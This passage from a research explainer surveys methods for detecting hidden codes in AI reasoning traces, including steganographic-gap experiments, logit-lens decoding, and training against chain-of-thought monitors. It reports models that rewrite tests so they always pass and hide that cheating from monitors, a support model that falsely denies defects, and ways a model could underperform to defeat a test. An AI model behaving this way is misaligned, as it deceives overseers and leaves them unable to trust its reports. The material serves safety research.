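Roytburg and colleagues found some direct evidence of missing concepts when they asked small models to judge whether traces were correct. On maths traces with planted errors, when one small model flagged an error, it was right more often for generators whose traces were more helpful (rank correlation 0.90). On graduate-level science questions, the correlation fell to −0.09 after they accounted for trace length. They attribute the drop to facts that the small models lacked and could not work out from the trace.

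*Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) found a similar limit with traces from OpenAI's Astra. When given these traces on maths problems, strong models nearly matched Astra's accuracy, but weaker ones, particularly Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano, fell further short. The paper suggests that compressed traces leave out steps that a weaker model can't reconstruct. A small predictor may therefore have increasing trouble with frontier traces even if they contain no secret code.

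### Comparing what a trace lets two models do

If a weaker model can use a legitimate new idea but not a code, a developer can test for usefulness instead of surprise. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, by Anwar and colleagues, develops this approach by comparing the generator with a trusted model that should have similar abilities but doesn't know the code. Both models attempt a task with and without the trace.

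The method is based on usable information, which is the improvement in a model's best achievable score from having the trace. With accuracy as the score,

usable information = accuracy with the trace − accuracy without it

Usable information depends on the reader, unlike information in Shannon's classical sense. An encrypted solution contains everything that the original does, but it has no usable information for a model that can't decrypt it. The steganographic gap is the difference between the two models:

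gap = usable information for the generator − usable information for the trusted model

normalised gap = gap ÷ usable information for the generator

In an invented example, the generator gains 50 points from each of two traces, one that uses Fermat's theorem and one that records its results in a code.

| Reader and trace | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace | Usable information | Gap | Normalised gap |
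| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generator, either trace | 40% | 90% | 50 points | | |
| Trusted model, theorem | 30% | 80% | 50 points | 0 points | 0 |
| Trusted model, code | 30% | 40% | 10 points | 40 points | 0.8 |

The trusted model can compute 7⁴ once the trace gives that as the next step, even if it never learned Fermat's theorem. It gains as much from the step as the generator does, so the gap is zero even though the step was surprising. The gap therefore distinguishes the theorem from the code, which surprisal could not do.

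An older version of usable information (Xu et al., 2020) measures how much the extra text raises the log-probability of the right answer. This is close to a surprise score, except that it scores the answer instead of the trace. Anwar and colleagues avoid log-probabilities because comparing them between models is brittle, hard to interpret and sensitive to differences in style. They also point out that overseers usually care about results such as accuracy. These objections also apply to the small-predictor method, which depends on the same kind of probability.

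### What the gap showed in experiments

Anwar and colleagues trained three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the coin-flip task from the paraphrasing section. The first reasoned in plain language, the second used the codewords "Sun" and "Moon", and the third could also use "East" and "West". The researchers then paired these models in different ways.

| Generator's codewords | Trusted model's codewords | Normalised gap |
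| --- | --- | --- |
| Sun, Moon, East, West | None | 0.92 |
| Sun, Moon | None | 0.70 |
| Sun, Moon, East, West | Sun, Moon | 0.29 |

The gap was about zero when the same model filled both roles and read its own traces. In both of the lower rows, the trusted model faced two unfamiliar words, yet the gaps were very different. A model that already knows "Sun" and "Moon" may be able to work out the other two words from context. So counting unfamiliar words is a poor substitute for testing what the trusted model can do.

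The plain-language model gained only about 4 points from the four-word traces, compared with 52 for the generator. It gained 48 points after the trained paraphraser described earlier had translated the traces, which suggests that the main obstacle was the code rather than a general inability to use traces.

The next experiment tests a weaker trusted model. Anwar and colleagues had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct solve grade-school maths problems, then encoded some of the words in its traces with Rot13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. The generator read the original traces, and the trusted model read the encoded ones. Gaps are in percentage points.

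| Share of words encoded | Gap with a 14-billion-parameter trusted model | Gap with a 3-billion-parameter trusted model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | −1.0 | −19.1 |
| 25% | 5.2 | −2.5 |
| 50% | 23.9 | 24.6 |
| 100% | 59.2 | 58.9 |

The gap of −19.1 arose because the smaller model had more room to improve. A readable trace raised its accuracy from 15% to 93% and the larger model's from 32% to 91%. A developer who treated any positive gap as a warning would therefore have missed a cipher that covered a quarter of the words.

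The family of the trusted model also seemed to matter. Anwar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to use a cipher that replaces pairs of letters when planning backdoors, then asked other models to recover the secret input that triggers each backdoor. With 5,000 training examples, the normalised gap was 0.10 for the original GPT-4.1 and 0.21 for GPT-4.1-mini, but 0.65 for GPT-5 and 0.55 for GPT-5-mini. Models from the generator's family may be better at reading its cipher. If so, a trusted model from the same family would make a code look more widely readable than it is.

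There are other explanations, though. The GPT-5 models often returned an empty reply when they received cipher text, perhaps because of their safety training, and this inflated their gaps. The cipher also left numbers unchanged, and the secret inputs were mostly numbers. The researchers excluded traces that contained the whole secret input in plain text, but a model might have pieced it together from fragments without breaking the cipher.

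This experiment also shows a weakness of the normalised gap. With 6,000 training examples, GPT-5's normalised gap rose to 1.00, its maximum. But the fine-tuned model recovered only 24% of the secrets, down from 87%, so the ordinary gap fell from 56 points to 24. It is therefore better to report both gaps.

More thinking time reduced the gap. Anwar and colleagues made two Qwen models reason for longer about the "Sun" and "Moon" traces by adding the word "Wait" whenever the models were about to stop, and instructed them not to solve the puzzle from scratch. As the token budget grew, the models worked out the codewords' meanings more often. A developer can therefore strengthen a trusted model without retraining it, although the codes in this test were very simple.

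In the last case, a Qwen2.5-7B model learned to write loan summaries in a positive tone for Welsh applicants and a negative tone for English ones, without naming the applicants' nationality. With these summaries, the trained model and the base model both predicted the loan decision correctly 88% of the time. The base model gained more from them, so the gap was negative. When the task was to name the applicant's nationality, neither model gained anything and the gap was zero. By this definition, the tone was not steganography, because it was a public code that anyone could read.

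That result is useful, but the summaries still led to decisions based on nationality, and a person might read many of them without noticing. Favourable and unfavourable wording also produced a 28-point gap in the experiment with six planted codes described in the paraphrasing section. The trusted model there had learned the task from ordinary summaries and relied mainly on the applicants' finances. So similar uses of tone counted as public or hidden depending on the trusted model.

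An unfamiliar style can inflate the gap as well. For the planted code that used capital or lower-case headings, the trusted model was right only 48% of the time, and the gap was 52 points. Its accuracy rose to 65% when it first rewrote each summary in its own style, so about a third of the original gap came from style rather than the code.

### What the method needs

Anwar and colleagues list three conditions. The developer must be able to capture the trace and show it to both models. The models' responses must be testable in a controlled setting, without real-world harm. Any hidden information must also affect the result during the test, because a model might store a message to use much later. A single chain of thought usually meets these conditions, but an agent with long-term memory might not.

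The developer also has to choose a task with known answers, and the choice can determine the result. In one experiment, researchers encoded every word of the maths traces with Rot13 but left the digits unchanged. The gap was 0.7 points for predicting the answer and 45 points for detecting planted sentences such as "I am in evaluation mode". The researchers suspect the trusted model could read the answer from the digits.

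Cheng and colleagues' findings add to this concern. The instructions in the gap experiments also required immediate answers, and in that situation a weaker model often just copies the stated result. If a coded trace ends with its answer in plain language, both models may answer correctly, and the gap will not reveal the code. The developer should remove the final answer, and any earlier statement of it, before the test.

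Anwar and colleagues prove that for any finite set of tasks, a hidden message can exist that produces no gap on any of them but does produce one on some other task. They also show that a message can be useless without a fact that the generator will see only in deployment. Suppose a trace hides the bit 1, which means "approve" if the date is even and "reject" if it is odd. If the test leaves out the date, the bit doesn't help and the gap is zero. Adding tasks and making the test more like deployment reduce these blind spots.

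A generator could also defeat the test by deliberately making poor use of its own trace. It would have to do about as badly as the trusted model to close the gap, which is harder if it doesn't know which trusted model the developer is using.

### Whether the gap avoids the missing-concept problem

The steganographic gap avoids the problem when a trace states an unfamiliar idea clearly enough for the trusted model to use, but not when the model still can't use it. If the trusted model could not calculate 7⁴, the Fermat trace would help only the generator, and a step that hides nothing would again look like a code.

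Anwar and colleagues prove this point with a noisy signal that contains no code. One reader can use the signal to guess a hidden bit correctly 69% of the time, while a weaker reader always gives the same answer and is right half the time, a gap of 19 points. They attribute such a result to an unsuitable trusted model rather than a fault in the measure. That is reasonable as a definition, but a developer who sees the 19-point gap still doesn't know whether it comes from a code or from an unsuitable trusted model.

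The proposed remedy is to repeat the test with trusted models of different abilities. A gap that persists with very capable models is stronger evidence of a code. If the gap disappears, that is weaker evidence against a code, because the better model may have either had the missing concept or deciphered the code. The experiment with thinking time showed that capable models are also better at breaking codes. For the most capable generator in existence, there may be no trusted model strong enough to settle the question.

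So the method moves much of the problem to the choice of trusted model, where it is somewhat easier to handle. Nobody can verify that the traces used for a surprisal baseline hide nothing, as the baseline requires, but a developer can check whether a trusted model has the necessary concepts by giving both models textbook solutions on the same subject and comparing how much each gains. If the trusted model gains far more or far less, as the 3-billion-parameter model did, the developer knows that the gaps measured with it will be misleading. The developer can't run this check for discoveries that no textbook covers.

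The gap also takes more computation to measure than surprisal. Anwar and colleagues normally sampled five traces per question and ten answers per trace, because a single right or wrong answer gives little information. They suggest screening traces with statistical methods that need little computation, and measuring the gap only for cases that need a closer look.

### Reading the generator's activations

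Another approach is to look for the concepts inside the generator instead of using a second model to infer them from the text. Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model to write its chain of thought in Rot13 while still answering in English. They then tried to recover the reasoning from the model's activations without using the cipher's key.

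They used a technique called the logit lens. A language model normally turns the activations of its last layer into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer, which shows what word the model would produce if it stopped there. While the model was writing a word in Rot13, the logit lens often produced the English version of that word from the intermediate-to-late layers, and it worked best around layer 58.

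Fang and Marks turned this into an automatic decoder. It collected the most likely word at each position, then dropped repeats and words that scored below a threshold. An 8-billion-parameter model rewrote the list as a readable paragraph. They tested the decoder on 50 questions that each needed two intermediate steps. One question described Sally Ride without naming her and asked for the capital of her home state. A larger model compared the paragraphs with the true reasoning and judged that the decoder had recovered a substantial part of it.

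The test conditions favoured the method, because the model learned the cipher through light fine-tuning on translations of English reasoning, which may have left its English representations largely intact. Fang and Marks warn that a code from reinforcement learning could be more complex and might not map neatly onto English. The logit lens can also only show words in the model's vocabulary, so a concept without its own word might appear as a confusing mixture of related words. An outside auditor who has only the trace can't use the method, but it could help a developer with full access distinguish the two 4s. Activity associated with remainders and primes would support the theorem as the explanation, while activity associated with an unrelated sum would suggest a code.

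## Training a model to be predictable

So far, the developer has scored traces without changing how the generator writes them. Daniel Kokotajlo's list of research ideas includes training the generator on the score, which would reward traces that a small predictor can follow and penalise leaps of logic. Ivanova and colleagues didn't train a model this way. Researchers in the experiments below used related rewards instead, so their results are indirect evidence about what a surprisal penalty would do.

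### What the penalty would favour

In reinforcement learning on problems with known answers, the simplest version of the penalty is

reward = correctness − λ × surprise of the trace

where correctness is 1 or 0 and λ sets the penalty's strength. Training compares several attempts at the same question. If some are right and others wrong, a small penalty hardly matters. If all are right, the penalty is the only difference between them, and it alone decides which attempts training reinforces. Many methods also divide by the spread of rewards within the group, so in that case even a tiny λ has a full-sized effect.

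The result depends on how the developer measures the surprise of a trace. In the apple problem, suppose that "Each apple costs two dollars." has six tokens and a total surprisal of 6 bits, with no token above 2 bits. As before, "She pays twelve dollars." has 5 bits when it follows that sentence and 10 bits when that sentence is left out.

| Trace | Tokens | Total (bits) | Mean (bits) | Highest token (bits) |
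| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unit price written | 11 | 11 | 1.0 | 2 |
| Unit price skipped | 5 | 10 | 2.0 | 6 |
| Unit price skipped, plus 15 tokens of predictable filler | 20 | about 10 | 0.5 | 6 |

A penalty on total surprise favours skipping the step that gives the unit price, because writing it adds more surprise than it removes. A penalty on mean surprise favours adding filler. Only a penalty on the most surprising token favours writing the step, so it comes closest to penalising leaps of logic.

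The model could avoid that penalty by leaving "twelve" out of the trace. It could write "I'll work out the price and then check it", do the arithmetic in its activations, and give the number only in its answer. The trace would then be easy to predict but contribute nothing to the answer. Scoring the answer as well would catch this, but it would also penalise correct answers that the predictor can't predict even from a complete trace.

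The penalty would also discourage codewords such as "river" but not the knapsack code, so training could replace a code the score detects with one it can't.

Some evidence suggests that a model can satisfy a reward for good reasoning without relying on the reasoning. In *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) penalised unfaithful reasoning and got traces that appeared to comply, but the answers often didn't depend on the content of those traces.

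### What happened when OpenAI trained against a monitor

The best-known experiment on rewarding acceptable-looking reasoning is by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They first used GPT-4o to monitor a frontier OpenAI model during training on coding tasks. The model had found ways to pass tests without doing the work, either by quitting the program before all the tests ran or by raising an error that skipped them. The monitor caught 60% of these cheats when it saw only the model's actions and 95% when it also saw the chain of thought.

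Baker and colleagues then tested the effect of making the monitor's verdict part of the reward. They trained a less capable model to repair small codebases until every test passed. The model was told not to change the tests, but the software allowed it to. They counted an attempt as cheating if all the tests passed, but at least one failed after they undid the model's changes to the tests.

When the model was rewarded only for passing tests, it cheated more and more during training and wrote openly about it in its chain of thought. By halfway through training, a GPT-4o monitor that read only the chain of thought caught nearly every cheat. Another copy of the model was rewarded only if it passed the tests without triggering this monitor. It solved more tasks honestly and cheated less, but still cheated at a substantial rate, and the share of cheats that the monitor caught fell to almost zero.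 In one trace, the chain of thought covers a few strategies and which files to look at, and then the model changes a test so that it always passes.

A surprisal penalty, unlike this monitor, doesn't target suspicious content. But in a coding task, a small predictor would assign high probability to a trace about strategies and files, so the same trace would probably score well under either reward. The cheats were simple enough to carry out without written reasoning, and the monitor didn't have access to the model's actions. More complicated cheats would be harder to hide this way, but that becomes less reassuring as models get better at solving problems without a chain of thought.

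Baker and colleagues also tried using the monitor without training on it, by sampling up to 32 attempts at a task and keeping the first that the monitor accepted. About a quarter of the way into training, cheats that the monitor accepted became much more common for the model trained against the monitor but stayed rare for the model trained without it. By midway through training, however, the model trained without the monitor often produced no acceptable attempt in 32.

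Early in training, under light pressure, the monitored model solved more tasks than the unmonitored one and cheated no more. A developer could stop training then if they knew when hiding began, but Baker and colleagues knew only because they had built tasks in which a program could detect the cheating.

### What later work found

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that training only on outputs can also obfuscate a model's reasoning, for two reasons. A model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may generalise this to its reasoning. Safe-looking reasoning also makes a safe-looking output more likely, so training reinforces that reasoning along with the output. Two countermeasures improved both monitorability and task performance compared with ordinary training.

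*Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* notes that when training puts pressure on the reasoning, the text stays legible in some experiments and degrades in others, and it proposes a framework for predicting which rewards degrade it. A surprisal penalty should be most dangerous on tasks where the most effective reasoning is also hard for the predictor to follow, because the model then gains from doing that reasoning somewhere the penalty doesn't apply.

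The damage may also be too narrow to show up in a general test. OpenAI reported that it had accidentally graded chains of thought while training some models. In response, Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes a hypothetical model that mentions misaligned goals in 0.1% of its attempts. The faulty grader affected 1.5% of attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking, so only about 15 attempts in a million would both mention such goals and be affected by the grader. The model might still learn to stop mentioning those goals while its overall monitorability score stayed the same. OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they thought this unlikely but couldn't share their reasons.

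### Rewarding traces that reveal the output

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker, Louizos and Krueger take a different approach, which needs no monitor and no examples of misbehaviour. They reward a trace for how much it reveals about the output that follows. The model makes several attempts at a prompt, and then computes how likely each output is after each of the traces:

reward = [log p(output after its own trace) − log (average p(output) after every trace in the group)] ÷ length of the output

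Suppose a model makes four attempts at a program. One program has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 after the other three traces. The average is 0.25, so the reward before division by length is log₂(0.8 / 0.25), or about 1.7 bits. If all four traces were the same bland text, the program would be equally likely after each and the reward would be zero. Averaged over many attempts, the reward before division by length estimates the mutual information between trace and output, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other once the prompt is known.

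The training method caps the reward within each group, so making an already informative trace more informative does not increase the reward. It also limits how far the model can change the outputs that follow a given trace, as measured by the χ² divergence. Without this limit, the model could raise its reward by learning a code in which "river" leads to one program and "stone" to another.

They tested the method on three models whose traces had become less useful to a monitor:

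| Model | What had damaged its traces | Measure | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-120B | A reward for shorter responses | Monitorability on science questions, from 0 to 4 | 3.48 | 3.66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Training to pass visible coding tests while evading a monitor | Share of cheats caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Documents about hiding product defects and about a monitor that could lead to a shutdown | Share of false denials caught | 39.5% | 93.1% |

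The first model had scored 3.79 before training with the reward for shorter responses, so the method recovered 56% of the drop in score while keeping 80% of the token savings. A language model assigned the scores by judging whether each trace was readable and contained the necessary reasoning. The method recovered 42% of the drop on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, and 24% on AIME problems. Rewarding longer traces worked at least as well on all three, though it used more tokens.

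Training changed the coding model's behaviour more than it changed how easily its cheating could be detected. The model's cheating fell from 86% of programs to 27%, and correct programs rose from 11% to 49%. When the researchers gave the new traces to the old model, it wrote correct programs 48% of the time, compared with 12% from its own traces. The old model could already write good code after honest reasoning, and training had made such reasoning more common. The monitor still missed nearly two-thirds of the remaining cheats, though it caught only 3.9% of the cheats by a model rewarded for length, whose traces were about as long.

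The third model, a customer-support assistant, denied known defects in 25% of relevant cases after training, down from 56%. The monitor's 93% is the most impressive figure in the table, but a separate comparison in the paper showed a rise from 32% to 63%, so the size of the gain depends on the evaluation.

The method also helped a model that hadn't been deliberately damaged. On three safety benchmarks, a monitor reading part of the trace better predicted whether the response would be unsafe. Its balanced accuracy, where 50% is guessing, rose from 64% to 75% on HarmBench and by about 5 points on the other two. These traces were slightly shorter than before, so extra length can't explain the gain. There is weaker evidence that reasoning had more influence on answers in undamaged models. On a set of ethical dilemmas, the share of traces with at least one influential passage rose from 15% to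 18%, well within the margin of error.

### How the method can fail

A model can earn this reward by copying the output into the trace. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), which used the same kind of reward while also training against a monitor, had raised this concern. Copying did occur in 35% of the coding traces, but deleting the copies lowered the share of cheats caught only from 37.4% to 35.6%.

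Without the limit on changing outputs, the model with shortened reasoning wrote traces nearly four times as long, its accuracy on science questions fell from 47% to 27%, and its monitorability got worse.

The generator itself computes the probabilities, so the reward doesn't test whether anyone else can read the trace. A code that the generator already understands would count as informative, and the limit would help preserve its meaning, because the limit only discourages new codes. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) addresses this with a separate reader. It rewards traces that let a simulator predict what the model would do if the input were changed.

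Anwar and colleagues say more work is needed to learn whether the gains persist under further training and deliberate evasion. They also haven't extended the method to agents that act over many steps, where comparing alternative continuations takes much more computation.

### Why informative and predictable are different goals

A surprisal penalty penalizes traces that are hard for the predictor to predict from the prompt. The mutual-information reward favors traces that make the output easier to predict. "I'll work out the price and then check it" incurs a small penalty but earns little reward, because it is predictable and gives little information about the output. "I'll make the test always pass" may surprise a small predictor, but it makes the program that follows much easier to predict.

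The two goals conflict at the extreme. The mean total surprisal limits how much a trace can reveal about the output, just as it limits how much a hidden message can carry. If training drove surprisal to zero, the model would write the same trace on every attempt at a prompt, so the trace could not indicate whether the model was about to cheat. Ordinary traces are far from this extreme, so training could cut much of their surprisal without losing the few bits that a monitor needs, although the penalty gives the model no reason to keep those bits.

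In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) rewarded a chain of thought for making later text easier to predict without the original prompt, so the model had to put the information it needed into the chain of thought. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on grade-school maths problems rose by 33 percentage points. Because the reward depends on a predictor's surprise at the text that follows the reasoning, smooth but empty reasoning is a poor strategy.

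### Whether to train on the score or keep it separate

The best argument for a penalty is that it would push against language drift. A passage like GPT-5's "Ear illusions" would incur a large penalty, so training would favor ordinary sentences instead. Predictability and monitorability can also improve together. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) links gains in monitorability during reinforcement learning to lower response entropy, though it found negligible gains from training on very hard tasks.

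Training a model to reason readably may make it perform worse. Sullivan and Koller, whose theorem links limits on drift to limits on reward, point out that a language penalty made DeepSeek's reasoning more readable but lowered its performance. A penalty based on a small predictor could be more restrictive, because it would apply to unfamiliar ideas as well as unfamiliar language. In the Fermat example, the penalty might lead the model to explain the theorem, which would be useful, or to avoid it and multiply by 7 a hundred times.

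Training on the score would also weaken it as a check. A low score would no longer distinguish a model that reasons plainly from one that has learned which text the predictor rates as likely. The developer could train with one predictor and keep another for testing, but this would help only if the two made different mistakes. Yang and colleagues' predictors agreed closely, so a model that learned to score low on one might well score low on another. Paraphrasing during training has the same problem if the model learns a code that survives it.

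If the score is kept out of training, the generator gets no reward for lowering it. A rise in surprisal then serves as a warning to the developer, because training hasn't taught the model to suppress it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* makes a similar case for leaving the chain of thought as a private space where the model isn't punished for what it thinks.

A developer can put pressure on the score without including it in the reward. Suppose 20 of 100 training runs develop hidden reasoning, and the score flags 12 of those and none of the others. If the developer discards the flagged runs and picks one of the remaining 88, the chance of hidden reasoning falls from 20% to 9%, but the score can't detect any of the eight bad runs that remain. Choosing once among a few runs applies much weaker pressure than rewarding millions of traces, but the pressure accumulates if the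 developer keeps adjusting the training and rerunning it until the score looks normal.

Baker and colleagues recognised a mild form of this in their own work. They used the monitor's alarms to decide which bugs in the training tasks to fix, so cheats the monitor missed were more likely to remain available and be reinforced. They found no evidence that this changed the model's reasoning. A developer who wants to use the score during development could keep a second detector, preferably one that relies on something other than surprisal, and not look at its results until they have made their final choice of model.
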